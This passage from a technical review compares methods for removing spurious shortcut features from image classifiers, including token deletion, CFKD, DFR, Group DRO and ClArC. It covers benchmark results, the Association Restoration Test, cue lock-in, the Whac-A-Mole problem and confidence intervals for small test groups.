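| ObjectNet | 33.3 | 40.3 | 54.3 | 36.2 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 30.3 | 37.2 | 48.5 | 32.9 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5 | 36.6 | 37.1 | 42.5 | 43.8 | 46.1 |

These gains may be overstated. In the paper's follow-up tests, the same method raised ViT-B's accuracy on ObjectNet from 35.1% to 42.3%, a gain of 7 points instead of 21, and on ImageNet-R by 3 points instead of 18. The paper's discussion describes the improvement on artworks as smaller than on ImageNet-A, which fits the follow-up figures but not the table. The method improves accuracy in both sets of results, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

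In follow-up tests, accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet rose about as much for classes left out of fine-tuning as for the 500 used in it, so the network had become less reliant on surroundings in general. Masks of the whole object worked nearly as well as masks of named parts, raising ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A by 8 points compared with 10. But whole-object masks lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 1.3 points, while masks of named parts raised it by 1 point.

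The concept list determines what counts as a shortcut, and the language model may list a shortcut as a valid concept. Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow context, giving water as possible evidence for a duck, but water is the shortcut to remove in Waterbirds. They also warn that GPT-4o-mini's lists may be imprecise for medical images and recommend lists from experts.

### What each method needs and where it has worked

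| Method | Networks repaired | Information needed | Computation | Shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token deletion | Supervised ViT-B/16 | Class labels; a person can check the shortcut | About 90 to 120 seconds on a laptop | Band-aids, letters and watermarks on the wrong class |
| Residual replacement model | Supervised ViT-B/16 | One image with the shortcut per class and a person to read the circuit | 12 to 14 hours of autoencoder training per model on a graphics card, then seconds per image | Shortcut shown without the object |
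| Singular-vector editing | CLIP ViT-L/14 | A description of the unwanted concept | A language model's ratings of 4,096 directions; no training | Birds on mismatched backgrounds |
| Concept-guided fine-tuning | ViT-B, DeiT-III, DINOv2, ConvNeXt-V2 | Class names and sample images of each class | Segmentation of 30 images per class, then 50 rounds on 1,500 images | New backgrounds, poses and styles |

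Only singular-vector editing depends on CLIP. The residual replacement study also includes autoencoders trained for CLIP and DINOv2, but it reports the repair only for the supervised transformer.

Concept-guided fine-tuning allows the most direct comparison with a convolutional network, because the researchers applied the same repairs to both architectures and tested them on the same images. ConvNeXt-V2 improved nearly as much as ViT-B on most test sets, so the method's success doesn't depend on anything specific to transformers. RRR also helped both networks by similar amounts. However, these test sets change many things at once, so a gain doesn't show that the network has stopped using a particular shortcut.

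The token deletion results are the most comparable to the earlier medical experiments. On knee X-rays with similar proportions of letters, the vision-language masks raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 3.0% to 19.1%, while token deletion raised the transformer's from 37.3% to 81.7%. The training sets, networks and repairs all differed, so the larger gain can't be attributed to the architecture alone. Kuhn and colleagues left Waterbirds out of their main tests because they consider transformers robust to its shortcut, but Le and colleagues' ViT-B/16 reached only 65% accuracy on its worst group.

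None of the four studies used the planted circle, timestamp or brightness change on which the CAV methods failed in ViT-B/16. Token deletion might work for the circle and the timestamp, which occupy particular squares. Neither deletion nor a relevance mask can separate the brightness change from the evidence of disease, so removing it would probably require finding a direction for brightness at a layer where the network hasn't yet merged the two.

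## Head-to-head comparisons with few counterexamples and on shifted data

Researchers who develop a repair method usually choose the datasets, networks and rival methods for testing it, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Some papers don't rerun the rival methods. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) tests its method on ViT-B/16 but takes results for rival methods from their original papers when available. Delzer and Bender instead applied five repair methods to the same trained networks, using as little data as a hospital might have.

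### Five repairs on the same networks

They used the Square, Smiling, Blond, Camelyon17 and Follicles datasets. Bender and colleagues had used the same five to test CFKD, which generates missing counterexamples.

For each of the first four, they made two versions with 1,000 images. In the *symmetric* version, the shortcut indicates the correct class in 98% of each class's images, which leaves two minority groups. In the *asymmetric* version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the shortcut, while 98% of the other class has the same value, which leaves one minority group. Every minority group has 8 training images and 2 validation images. They kept the natural proportions of Follicles, which has 93 training images in its smallest group.

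The researchers trained a ResNet18 from random weights on each of these nine versions and then applied every repair to that network. They supplied correct group labels to all methods except CFKD, which doesn't use them. They also fine-tuned the layers after P-ClArC's projection, a step the method doesn't normally require. The table shows average group accuracy in percent, with worst group accuracy in parentheses. The last row gives the mean gain across the nine versions in percentage points.

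| Version | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 78.6 (37.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
| Square, asymmetric | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 85.2 (63.0) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 (7.3) | 57.5 (34.1) | 56.3 (4.8) | 65.9 (27.6) | 68.7 (32.6) | 79.6 (51.2) |
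| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 65.6 (14.3) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.4 (38.8) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 (40.6) | 76.9 (41.8) | 77.2 (43.0) | 77.1 (55.8) | 78.6 (66.1) | 87.2 (67.9) |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
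| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |
| **Mean gain** | | **4.2 (13.6)** | **6.6 (26.1)** | **10.6 (25.7)** | **14.3 (38.3)** | **19.4 (41.2)** |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. Its lead was much smaller on worst group accuracy, where it ranked first on four versions and RR-ClArC ranked first on three.

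The biggest exception is asymmetric Camelyon17. DFR had the highest average accuracy, though P-ClArC and Group DRO were within a point of it, and Group DRO's worst group accuracy was 10 points higher than the next method's. CFKD left the average unchanged and lowered worst group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the generated images and found nothing obviously wrong. Some showed altered cells and others only a different tint, but it takes a pathologist to judge whether they are realistic. On the symmetric version, CFKD raised the average by 23 points, but its worst group accuracy was still lower than that of Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC.

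On Blond, no method except CFKD raised the average by more than 2.4 points. The shortcut in this dataset is gender, which shows in many features, such as beards, makeup and hairstyles, and eight images can't cover them all. RR-ClArC still raised worst-group accuracy by 18 and 26 points on the two versions of Blond, so it must have lost accuracy on other groups. Only Group DRO and P-ClArC improved the average on all nine dataset versions.

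### When SpRAy supplies the labels

Correct group labels are rarely available in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, which clusters the network's explanations. They got usable labels for five of the nine versions: both versions of Square, symmetric Smiling, asymmetric Camelyon17 and Follicles. (One sentence in the paper lists symmetric Smiling among the failures, but the tables and the later discussion show that the asymmetric version failed.)

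Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, perhaps because the groups differ so much in size. The researchers had to plot the images in two dimensions, try many settings and outline the clusters by hand. They already knew which shortcut to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have reproduced the result. Only the labels for Square were nearly perfect. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the minority groups, only 6 of which had the right shortcut label.

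Some clusters reflected a different feature from the one the researchers wanted. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of a few of them, all showing healthy tissue. In Blond, it often grouped faces by background color. These may be real shortcuts that arose by chance in a small dataset. They would be useful to someone searching for unknown shortcuts, but they don't help to label a known one.

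The next table shows how much the labels mattered on the five usable versions, measured by the mean gain in average group accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Correct labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Group DRO | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| P-ClArC | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 21.3 | 21.3 |

RR-ClArC's results varied most. With SpRAy labels, its average group accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on symmetric Smiling and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, which is worse than no repair. On symmetric Square it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, a difference that label errors can't explain because the two sets of labels were almost identical.

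### Choosing settings with two validation images

A better explanation is how the researchers chose each method's settings. They tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. With only two images per minority group, this average depends heavily on luck.

A symmetric version has four validation counterexamples, so a repaired network that gets half of all counterexamples right has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of getting all four right. If a search covers 100 settings that all produce such networks, and their errors are independent, about six will look perfect on the minority groups. A much better network that gets 90% of counterexamples right has only a 66% chance of looking perfect, so the search can easily select a worse network that happened to get all four right.

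The measure can be misleading. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network made two errors on the 200 validation images, both in the same minority group. Its average group accuracy was therefore 75% on the validation images, compared with 55.3% on the test images.

For several repairs, the validation images led to a poor choice of settings. With P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, a projection after the first layer did best on the validation images, but test accuracy was highest with a projection after the sixth. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC network used an SVM's CAV and reached 76.6%, while the same settings with a Pattern-CAV would have reached 81.1%. For RR-ClArC on symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, the network that ranked twelfth on the validation images would have done about as well as the best one found with correct labels. The CAV was evidently good enough, and the wrong choice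 came from mislabeled validation images.

Methods with few settings are less affected by this problem. DFR had almost nothing to tune, and for Group DRO the researchers tuned only the weight penalty. For RR-ClArC, they searched over the layer, the type of CAV, the form of the penalty and strengths from 0.1 to 10⁷. They found that small changes in these settings could change accuracy drastically, and that settings that worked well on one version of a dataset could fail on another.

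### How fair the comparison is

The study doesn't independently confirm that CFKD works best. Both of its authors also co-wrote the 2025 paper on CFKD, with Bender as first author. On the five versions that the two papers share, the results for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC are identical to the decimal, so they are probably from the same runs. The new evidence comes from the four asymmetric versions and the runs with SpRAy labels. DFR's results differ between the papers by up to 9 points in either direction. The uncorrected network's accuracy on Follicles is 65.9% in the earlier paper and 72.5% in the later one, which shrinks CFKD's gain there from 18 points to 11.

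As in the earlier paper, CFKD's teacher was a second network trained on balanced data for the same task. Delzer and Bender treat it as a stand-in for a human expert, but the comparison can't show how much of CFKD's lead comes from the method rather than the teacher. One could find out by also giving DFR or Group DRO the images the teacher was trained on.

The test setup put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, the researchers refitted the last layer on training images instead of held-out ones. In eight of the nine versions they used 32 images, and the network usually classified most or all of them correctly already. The loss was then close to zero, so refitting changed little. DFR made its largest gain, 10 points, on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network had classified only 81.6% of them correctly. The researchers also left out the penalty that sets unhelpful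 weights to zero and started from random weights instead of ImageNet weights. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that both choices lower DFR's accuracy on Waterbirds.

Delzer and Bender suggest that DFR did badly on simple shortcuts because it changes only the last layer. However, they also fine-tuned only the last layer for CFKD, and that raised accuracy on symmetric Square from 51.1% to 94.5%. So the earlier layers must have contained enough information about the core feature, and DFR must have lacked suitable images.

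The ranking may also depend on the starting network. Bender and colleagues repeated the symmetric Camelyon17 experiment with UNI, a large pretrained network for tissue images, and trained only a new last layer. Average group accuracy was 70.6% before any repair, 73.6% with DFR and 75.2% with CFKD. CFKD led DFR by 1.6 points, compared with 6.8 points for the ResNet18 that the same paper trained from random weights.

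### A changed correlation and an unseen hospital

The study's Camelyon17 training and test images come from the same two hospitals, and only the proportions differ. One hospital supplies most of the cancer images in the training set, while each supplies an equal share in the test set. The test shows whether the network still works when the hospital no longer predicts the label, but not whether it would work on images from a third hospital.

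A repair can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose one activation is 1 for images from hospital B and another is 1 for images from hospital C, while both are 0 for hospital A. A CAV fitted to images from A and B points along the first activation. Projecting it out removes the difference between A and B, but images from C still differ from both, and the head has not learned to handle that difference.

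Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, studied a larger change in the correlation. They built the protection into training instead of repairing trained networks. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Another was to detect drusen, small deposits in the eye, with a deliberately added image filter as the shortcut. The shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images. They tested the networks on a balanced set, where the shortcut did not predict the label, and on an inverted set, where it pointed to the wrong class 95% of the time.

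They compared ordinary training with several remedies. *Rebalancing* shows the rare combinations of label and shortcut more often. *Adversarial training* rewards the network when a second classifier can't predict the shortcut from its activations. Other methods split the network's last activations into a part $z_1$ for the disease and a part $z_2$ for the shortcut, and penalize any dependence between them:

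$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2).$$

One choice for $D$ is distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are statistically independent. Another is an estimate of their mutual information, which has the same property. The table shows AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance level.

| Training | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, inverted | Eye scans, balanced | Eye scans, inverted |
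|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 46 | 92 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 96 | 90 |
| Adversarial | 83 | 64 | 97 | 93 |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 95 | 88 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 99 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 88 | 85 | 97 | 97 |

On the inverted X-ray set, rebalancing alone gained 38 points and the best methods gained 39, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The more elaborate methods helped more on the eye scans. Rebalancing probably worked so well on the X-rays because the counterexamples came from a pool of about 100,000 images.

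Rebalancing largely stopped the network from relying on the patient's sex, but the network still encoded it. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could predict sex from the disease part with 67% accuracy, compared with 85% after ordinary training and 54% after distance correlation with rebalancing.

All the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so this study doesn't test an unseen hospital either.

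### Broader benchmarks and the missing baseline

*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 methods using shared code and five training runs each. Most of these methods apply from the start of training. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for six of the 12. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car.

| Method | Uses shortcut labels | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
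|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | 48.9 | 66.4 | 20.0 |
| Domain Independent (a separate output layer for each value of the shortcut) | Yes | 84.9 | 91.6 | 86.1 |
| BAdd (adds shortcut features during training so the network needn't learn them) | Yes | 89.0 | 94.0 | 84.6 |
| Just Train Twice (extra weight on a first model's errors) | No | 74.7 | 90.9 | 72.5 |
| Learning from Failure (extra weight on images that a biased second model gets wrong) | No | 58.6 | 94.4 | 46.9 |
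| MAVias (foundation models list possible shortcuts) | No | 84.9 | 95.9 | 80.8 |

Good results on Waterbirds don't guarantee good results elsewhere. BAdd and MAVias, which scored highest on CelebA and Waterbirds, are the researchers' own methods.

Group DRO's low scores are surprising. Sarridis and colleagues attribute its failure on UrbanCars to the dataset's two shortcuts, but it also did badly on the two datasets with only one shortcut. Weak regularization is a more likely reason. Sagawa and colleagues had found that Group DRO needs a strong weight penalty or early stopping, but the only special setting that *VB-Mitigator* lists for it is a step size. The weight penalty on Waterbirds was the standard 0.0001.

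The results tables also lack a row for ordinary training, so readers can't tell how much any method gained. Ten of the twelve methods in *VB-Mitigator* scored between 90.9% and 95.9% on Waterbirds, although they work in very different ways. Ordinary training might have done nearly as well with the same settings. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds for ordinary training, but in a different setup, so subtracting that figure from the *VB-Mitigator* scores would be misleading.

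Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, asked whether benchmarks agree on which methods are best. Often they don't. Among 22 methods, DFR was the best on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. To explain such differences, the researchers measured how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary network})}.$$

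The reweighted network is trained so that small groups count as much as large ones. If it assigns a much higher probability to the correct labels, $K$ is large and the shortcut is the main problem. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++, where the worst group is evidently hard for other reasons.

Bell and colleagues recommend computing $K$ for a new dataset and using the method that works best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. In their test, choosing a method this way beat Group DRO, the best method on average, on six of eight datasets. But the gains were small and one of the losses was larger, so the mean improvement was about 0.3 points. $K$ is more useful for checking whether removing a shortcut is likely to help. Reweighting, resampling and Group DRO were among the most consistent methods across the benchmarks.

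Bell et al. and Delzer and Bender both cite earlier comparisons in which well-tuned ordinary training did about as well as specialized methods. To test a specialized method fairly, researchers therefore need to compare it with ordinary training that has been tuned just as carefully.

### Choosing a method

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they require group labels for the training images, only for the validation images, or not at all. It puts Just Train Twice among the methods that need validation labels, but Sarridis and colleagues count it as needing none. The method trains without group labels, but choosing its settings by worst group accuracy requires them.

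The number of counterexamples matters as much as the labels. The table suggests where to start.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of labeled counterexamples in each minority group that the network hasn't seen | DFR | Refitting one layer, usually within minutes |
| Group labels for all training images and hundreds of counterexamples | Rebalancing, or Group DRO with strong regularization | A full training run |
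| A handful of counterexamples and a convolutional network | P-ClArC with brief fine-tuning, then RR-ClArC if there are enough validation images to tune it | One or two minutes per setting for P-ClArC, much longer for RR-ClArC |
| A Vision Transformer and a shortcut confined to a small region | Token deletion with a refitted last layer | About two minutes on a laptop |
| A shortcut that always accompanies the label | CFKD with an expert as the teacher | Training a generative model and judging thousands of image pairs |
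| No possibility of further training | R-ClArC for convolutional networks, SpuFix for either kind | Labeling the artifact or inspecting components |

There is less evidence for Vision Transformers, because almost all the results obtained under shared conditions in these comparisons come from convolutional networks. DFR is a reasonable first choice for transformers too, because it worked well for Le and colleagues on skin lesions. CAV methods are a poor choice for transformers unless someone finds a better layer than those tested so far.

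The methods need very different amounts of computation, even on 800 images. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, Group DRO often took several hundred passes through the data, and up to two hours. RR-ClArC took more than 200 passes in some cases, each 10% to 100% slower than in ordinary training, and the search for settings multiplied that time. CFKD needed the most computation. With four generated images for each of 1,000 originals, a human teacher who spent five seconds on each pair would need about five and a half hours.

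Anyone who can collect more counterexamples should set some aside for validation. If a network classifies 80% of a group correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 28 percentage points with 2 images, 8 with 25 and 4 with 100. Two images per group are too few to distinguish any of the methods in the first table, but 100 would be enough to detect most of the larger differences.

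## Testing whether the shortcut is gone

Saying that a shortcut is gone can mean that the artifact no longer changes the predictions, that its presence no longer shows in the activations, or that the classifier couldn't easily use it again.

A simple linear head shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the head computes the score $w_1a_1 + 0.5a_2$ and labels a lesion benign if the score is above 1. The activation $a_1$ is 1 if there is a band-aid and 0 if not. One malignant lesion has $a_2 = 1$, so without a band-aid it scores 0.5 and is correctly labeled malignant. The table shows the effect of adding a band-aid before and after two possible repairs.

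| Head | $w_1$ | Score with a band-aid | Score if the band-aid activation doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 2 | 2.5 (benign) | 4.5 (benign) |
| Complete repair | 0 | 0.5 (malignant) | 0.5 (malignant) |
| Partial repair | 0.3 | 0.8 (malignant) | 1.1 (benign) |

In all three cases, $a_1$ shows whether the band-aid is present. After the complete repair, the band-aid no longer affects the diagnosis, so readable information isn't necessarily used. After the partial repair, the label is correct, but a stronger band-aid signal would make it wrong again. Measuring sensitivity along a CAV doesn't establish whether the shortcut is gone either, since the medical Vision Transformer kept most of its errors after its sensitivity had fallen to zero.

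### The Association Restoration Test

Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, propose a way to detect partial repairs. Their test, ART for short, amplifies whatever trace of the shortcut remains in the inputs to the last layer and checks whether the original last layer responds to it. It needs images labeled with both their class and the shortcut feature:

1. For each class $c$, subtract the mean $\mu_c$ of the class from the last-layer inputs $h$. Then remove half of the component along the direction that separates the classes.
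2. Take the difference between the means of the images with and without the shortcut feature, and scale it to length 1. This direction, $u_c$, is a Pattern-CAV for one class with part of the label information removed.
3. Skip the class if the two sets of images overlap too much along $u_c$, or if either has fewer than 20 images.
4. In separate test images, exaggerate the component along $u_c$:

$$h' = h + \beta\, u_c\,\big(u_c \cdot (h - \mu_c)\big).$$

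5. Compute the predictions from $h'$ with the original last layer.

The main tests used $\beta = 2$, which triples an image's distance from the class mean along $u_c$. If half the images of a class have a band-aid, the mean of $a_1$ is 0.5, so an activation of 1 becomes 2, as in the last column above.

Lu and Ji examined ResNet50 on Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoDogs, where small dogs are usually indoors and big dogs outdoors. They tested Group DRO, DFR, Just Train Twice and four methods for forgetting images or classes (NegGrad+, SCRUB, SalUn and SSD), which they adapted to target the shortcut instead. They didn't test a Vision Transformer, RRR or any of the ClArC methods.

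None of these repairs made the shortcut much harder to detect in the networks' activations. Within a class, a linear classifier could detect it in the uncorrected networks with 85.0% accuracy on Waterbirds, 77.6% on CelebA and 95.1% on SpuCoDogs. After repair, its accuracy averaged 84.6%, 77.4% and 95.2% across the seven methods. The next table shows percent accuracy on the worst group before and after amplification.

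| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.8 → 4.5 | 36.7 → 13.9 | 33.4 → 2.0 |
| Training on balanced groups | 50.3 → 47.3 | 80.6 → 77.9 | 77.4 → 75.2 |
| Group DRO | 64.0 → 55.3 | 82.6 → 58.9 | 85.6 → 74.8 |
| DFR | 81.3 → 72.1 | 81.7 → 57.2 | 86.0 → 74.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 30.3 → 23.2 | 78.5 → 51.7 | 83.0 → 71.6 |
| NegGrad+, adapted | 38.9 → 10.7 | 81.8 → 46.1 | 70.6 → 34.4 |
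| SCRUB, adapted | 28.3 → 8.4 | 57.2 → 24.4 | 55.8 → 10.0 |
| SalUn, adapted | 20.6 → 7.8 | 82.8 → 53.9 | 68.0 → 23.6 |
| SSD, adapted | 36.8 → 16.7 | 81.1 → 33.3 | 64.6 → 43.6 |

On CelebA, SSD and balanced training looked equally good by worst-group accuracy before amplification, but SSD lost 48 points after amplification, while balanced training lost only 3.

A drop in this table doesn't prove there is a shortcut, though, because amplifying the direction that separates the classes lowered worst-group accuracy about as much. Lu and Ji therefore also measured the share of counterexamples that the network assigned to the class the shortcut pointed to. On average, ART raised this share by 18 to 36 percentage points, depending on the dataset, while amplifying the class direction raised it by at most 2.5.

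Some of these counts can't be right. With two classes, every error on a counterexample agrees with the shortcut, so the share can't exceed the error rate of the worst group. For DFR on Waterbirds, that limit is 27.9% after amplification, but the published figures add up to 55.4%.

The result also depends heavily on step 1. When the researchers removed all of the class direction instead of half, the average drop on CelebA shrank from 32.2 points to 1.9. The directions may have mostly captured the label. The shortcut may also work by pushing activations along the class direction, in which case removing that direction hides the shortcut from the test.

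ART is best used as a warning sign. Tripling a component may produce activations that no real image would cause, and a network that passes the test may still respond to the shortcut nonlinearly, as Lu and Ji acknowledge.

### When a cue disappears from only one layer

The full title of *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) states that image classifiers keep using visual cues after those cues are removed. Here, "removed" means that Wang and Lu erased the cue's trace at its original position in a single layer, during a single prediction. They didn't remove anything from the network's weights, so the result doesn't show that repaired networks relapse. It also doesn't show that removing an artifact from a picture doesn't help, because they only kept images for which removing the cue lowered the score of the predicted class by at least 0.5.

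They ran each image through the network with and without the cue. At layer $l$, they replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the run without it, then let the network finish. If $z$ is the score with the cue, $z_0$ the score without it and $z_l$ the score after the replacement, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes is

$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z_0}.$$

If a cue raises a score from 1 to 5 and the replacement brings it down to 2, then $W_l = 3/4$.

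The replacement undid most of the effect in early layers but stopped working in later ones, because information about the cue had spread to other positions. Wang and Lu call this *lock-in* and date it from the point where $W_l$ stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. On Waterbirds, lock-in occurred in 91% of cases in ResNet50 and 93% in ViT-B/16, typically around 60% of the way through the network.

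The experiment's design partly guarantees this result for the Vision Transformer. The researchers never replaced the class token, and the final layer uses only that token, so replacing image tokens after the last block can't have any effect. The result for ResNet50 is more informative because its final average includes the replaced positions. Replacing a larger area around the cue delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it.

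Wang and Lu also trained a module to reconstruct what the activations would have been without the cue. In ResNet50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.3% when the module acted halfway through the network and 81.9% when it acted near the end. For ViT-B/16, the figures were 91.8% and 83.6%. Cleaning up only the artifact's original position in a late layer can therefore leave much of its influence in place. An artifact that has vanished from that position may still affect the prediction, and testing whether it does requires changing the image and measuring the output.

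### When removing one shortcut exposes another

A network can pass such a test for one artifact and do worse on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built UrbanCars, a dataset for distinguishing city cars from country cars. The background and an object beside the car each match the label in 95% of the training images. The table shows ResNet50's percent accuracy when one or both of these shortcuts point to the wrong class, calculated from the gaps reported in the paper.

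| Method | Shortcut labels used | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None in training | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group DRO | Both | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| DFR | Background | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| DFR | Object | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |
| DFR | Both | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |

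When Group DRO corrected only for the background, accuracy fell by 17 points on images with a misleading object. It rose by 11 points on the hardest images, where both the background and the object are misleading, so testing only on those would not have shown the drop. DFR's losses were smaller, and its 2.6-point drop on images with a misleading object could be due to chance, since the test set has only about 250 such images.

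This can happen without the network relying more on the object. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyzes a linear model in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the score of the correct class if it points the right way and subtracts that amount if it doesn't. The network is right when the total is positive. Suppose the amounts are 1 for the car itself, 2 for the background and 1.5 for the object.

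| Misleading features | Total before | Total without the background shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Background | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Object | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The object's influence stays at 1.5, but a misleading background no longer outweighs it, and the lowest total rises from −2.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower the accuracy of other groups.

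Alavi then tested the prediction on bird photographs containing two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training ResNet50 on images with randomized backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In a version of ViT-B/16 from CLIP, the average changes also all went in the predicted direction.

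### A test procedure

These results suggest a procedure for testing a repaired classifier. It should use images that played no part in training, repairing or choosing settings.

1. **Insert the artifact into images of every class.** Compare each image with its unedited version, and record the scores as well as the labels. Li and colleagues added a watermark to all the ImageNet validation images, which lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, so a test on that class alone would have made the watermark look helpful. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) uses two test sets of chest X-rays, one with a symbol on every image that shows the condition and one with the symbol on every image that doesn't. A large difference in accuracy between them reveals reliance on the symbol.

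2. **Remove the artifact from real images.** A network may treat pasted artifacts differently from real ones, so both tests are necessary. Each also needs a placebo, a similar edit that leaves the shortcut unchanged, such as replacing one land background with another. When Alavi compared edits only with minor pixel changes, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebos. Using placebos as the comparison eliminated these false alarms.

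3. **Report the accuracy of every group, with a confidence interval.** With two shortcuts and two classes there are eight groups, and the worst one can improve while others decline.

4. **Report accuracy on clean images for each class.** This exposes collateral damage. It also shows whether the network has merely started to call more lesions malignant, as happened when Le and colleagues applied DFR to skin lesions.

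5. **Test on images from an unseen source.** For a medical classifier, this could be a hospital or camera that supplied no images for training or repair. The artifact may look different there, for instance if the hospital uses another brand of band-aid. If accuracy is low, repeating steps 1 and 2 on these images helps to tell whether the artifact is responsible.

6. **Search the repaired network for other shortcuts.** *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests only cover known shortcuts, and that removing those can lead a network to exploit unknown ones. Running SpRAy or PCX again may reveal them. It helps to look for changes in the scores, because several shortcuts can mask one another. In a network with eight of them, changing one at a time rarely changed the label, so a test based on labels found nothing in three of Alavi's five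 training runs. A test based on scores found all eight.

### A confidence interval for a small group

Suppose the test set contains 20 malignant lesions with a band-aid, and the repaired network classifies 18 of them correctly. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives

$$0.9 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{20}} = 0.9 \pm 0.13,$$

or 77% to 103%, which is impossible. For small groups, the Clopper–Pearson interval is safer. If $X$ is the number of correct answers out of 20, its limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ are the accuracies that satisfy

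$$P(X \ge 18 \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 18 \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

If a repaired classifier gets 18 of 20 test images right, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 68.3% to 98.8%. Another repair that gets 15 of the 20 right has an interval of 50.9% to 91.3%, so this test gives little reason to prefer one over the other. With 180 correct out of 200, the interval would be about 85% to 94%. Showing by the same method that accuracy on a group is at least 95% would take at least 72 images, all classified correctly.

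Worst-group accuracy needs wider intervals because it is the lowest of several uncertain numbers. To be 95% confident about four groups at once, one can replace the probability of 0.025 in each tail with 0.025/4. The interval for 18 correct out of 20 then becomes 62% to 99%.

The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. Five photographs of the same lesion provide less information than photographs of five different lesions. Wang and Lu had a similar problem because one picture could supply two test cases, one for the background and one for the object. They estimated their intervals by repeatedly sampling whole pictures at random, which kept the related cases together. With medical images, one can sample patients in the same way.
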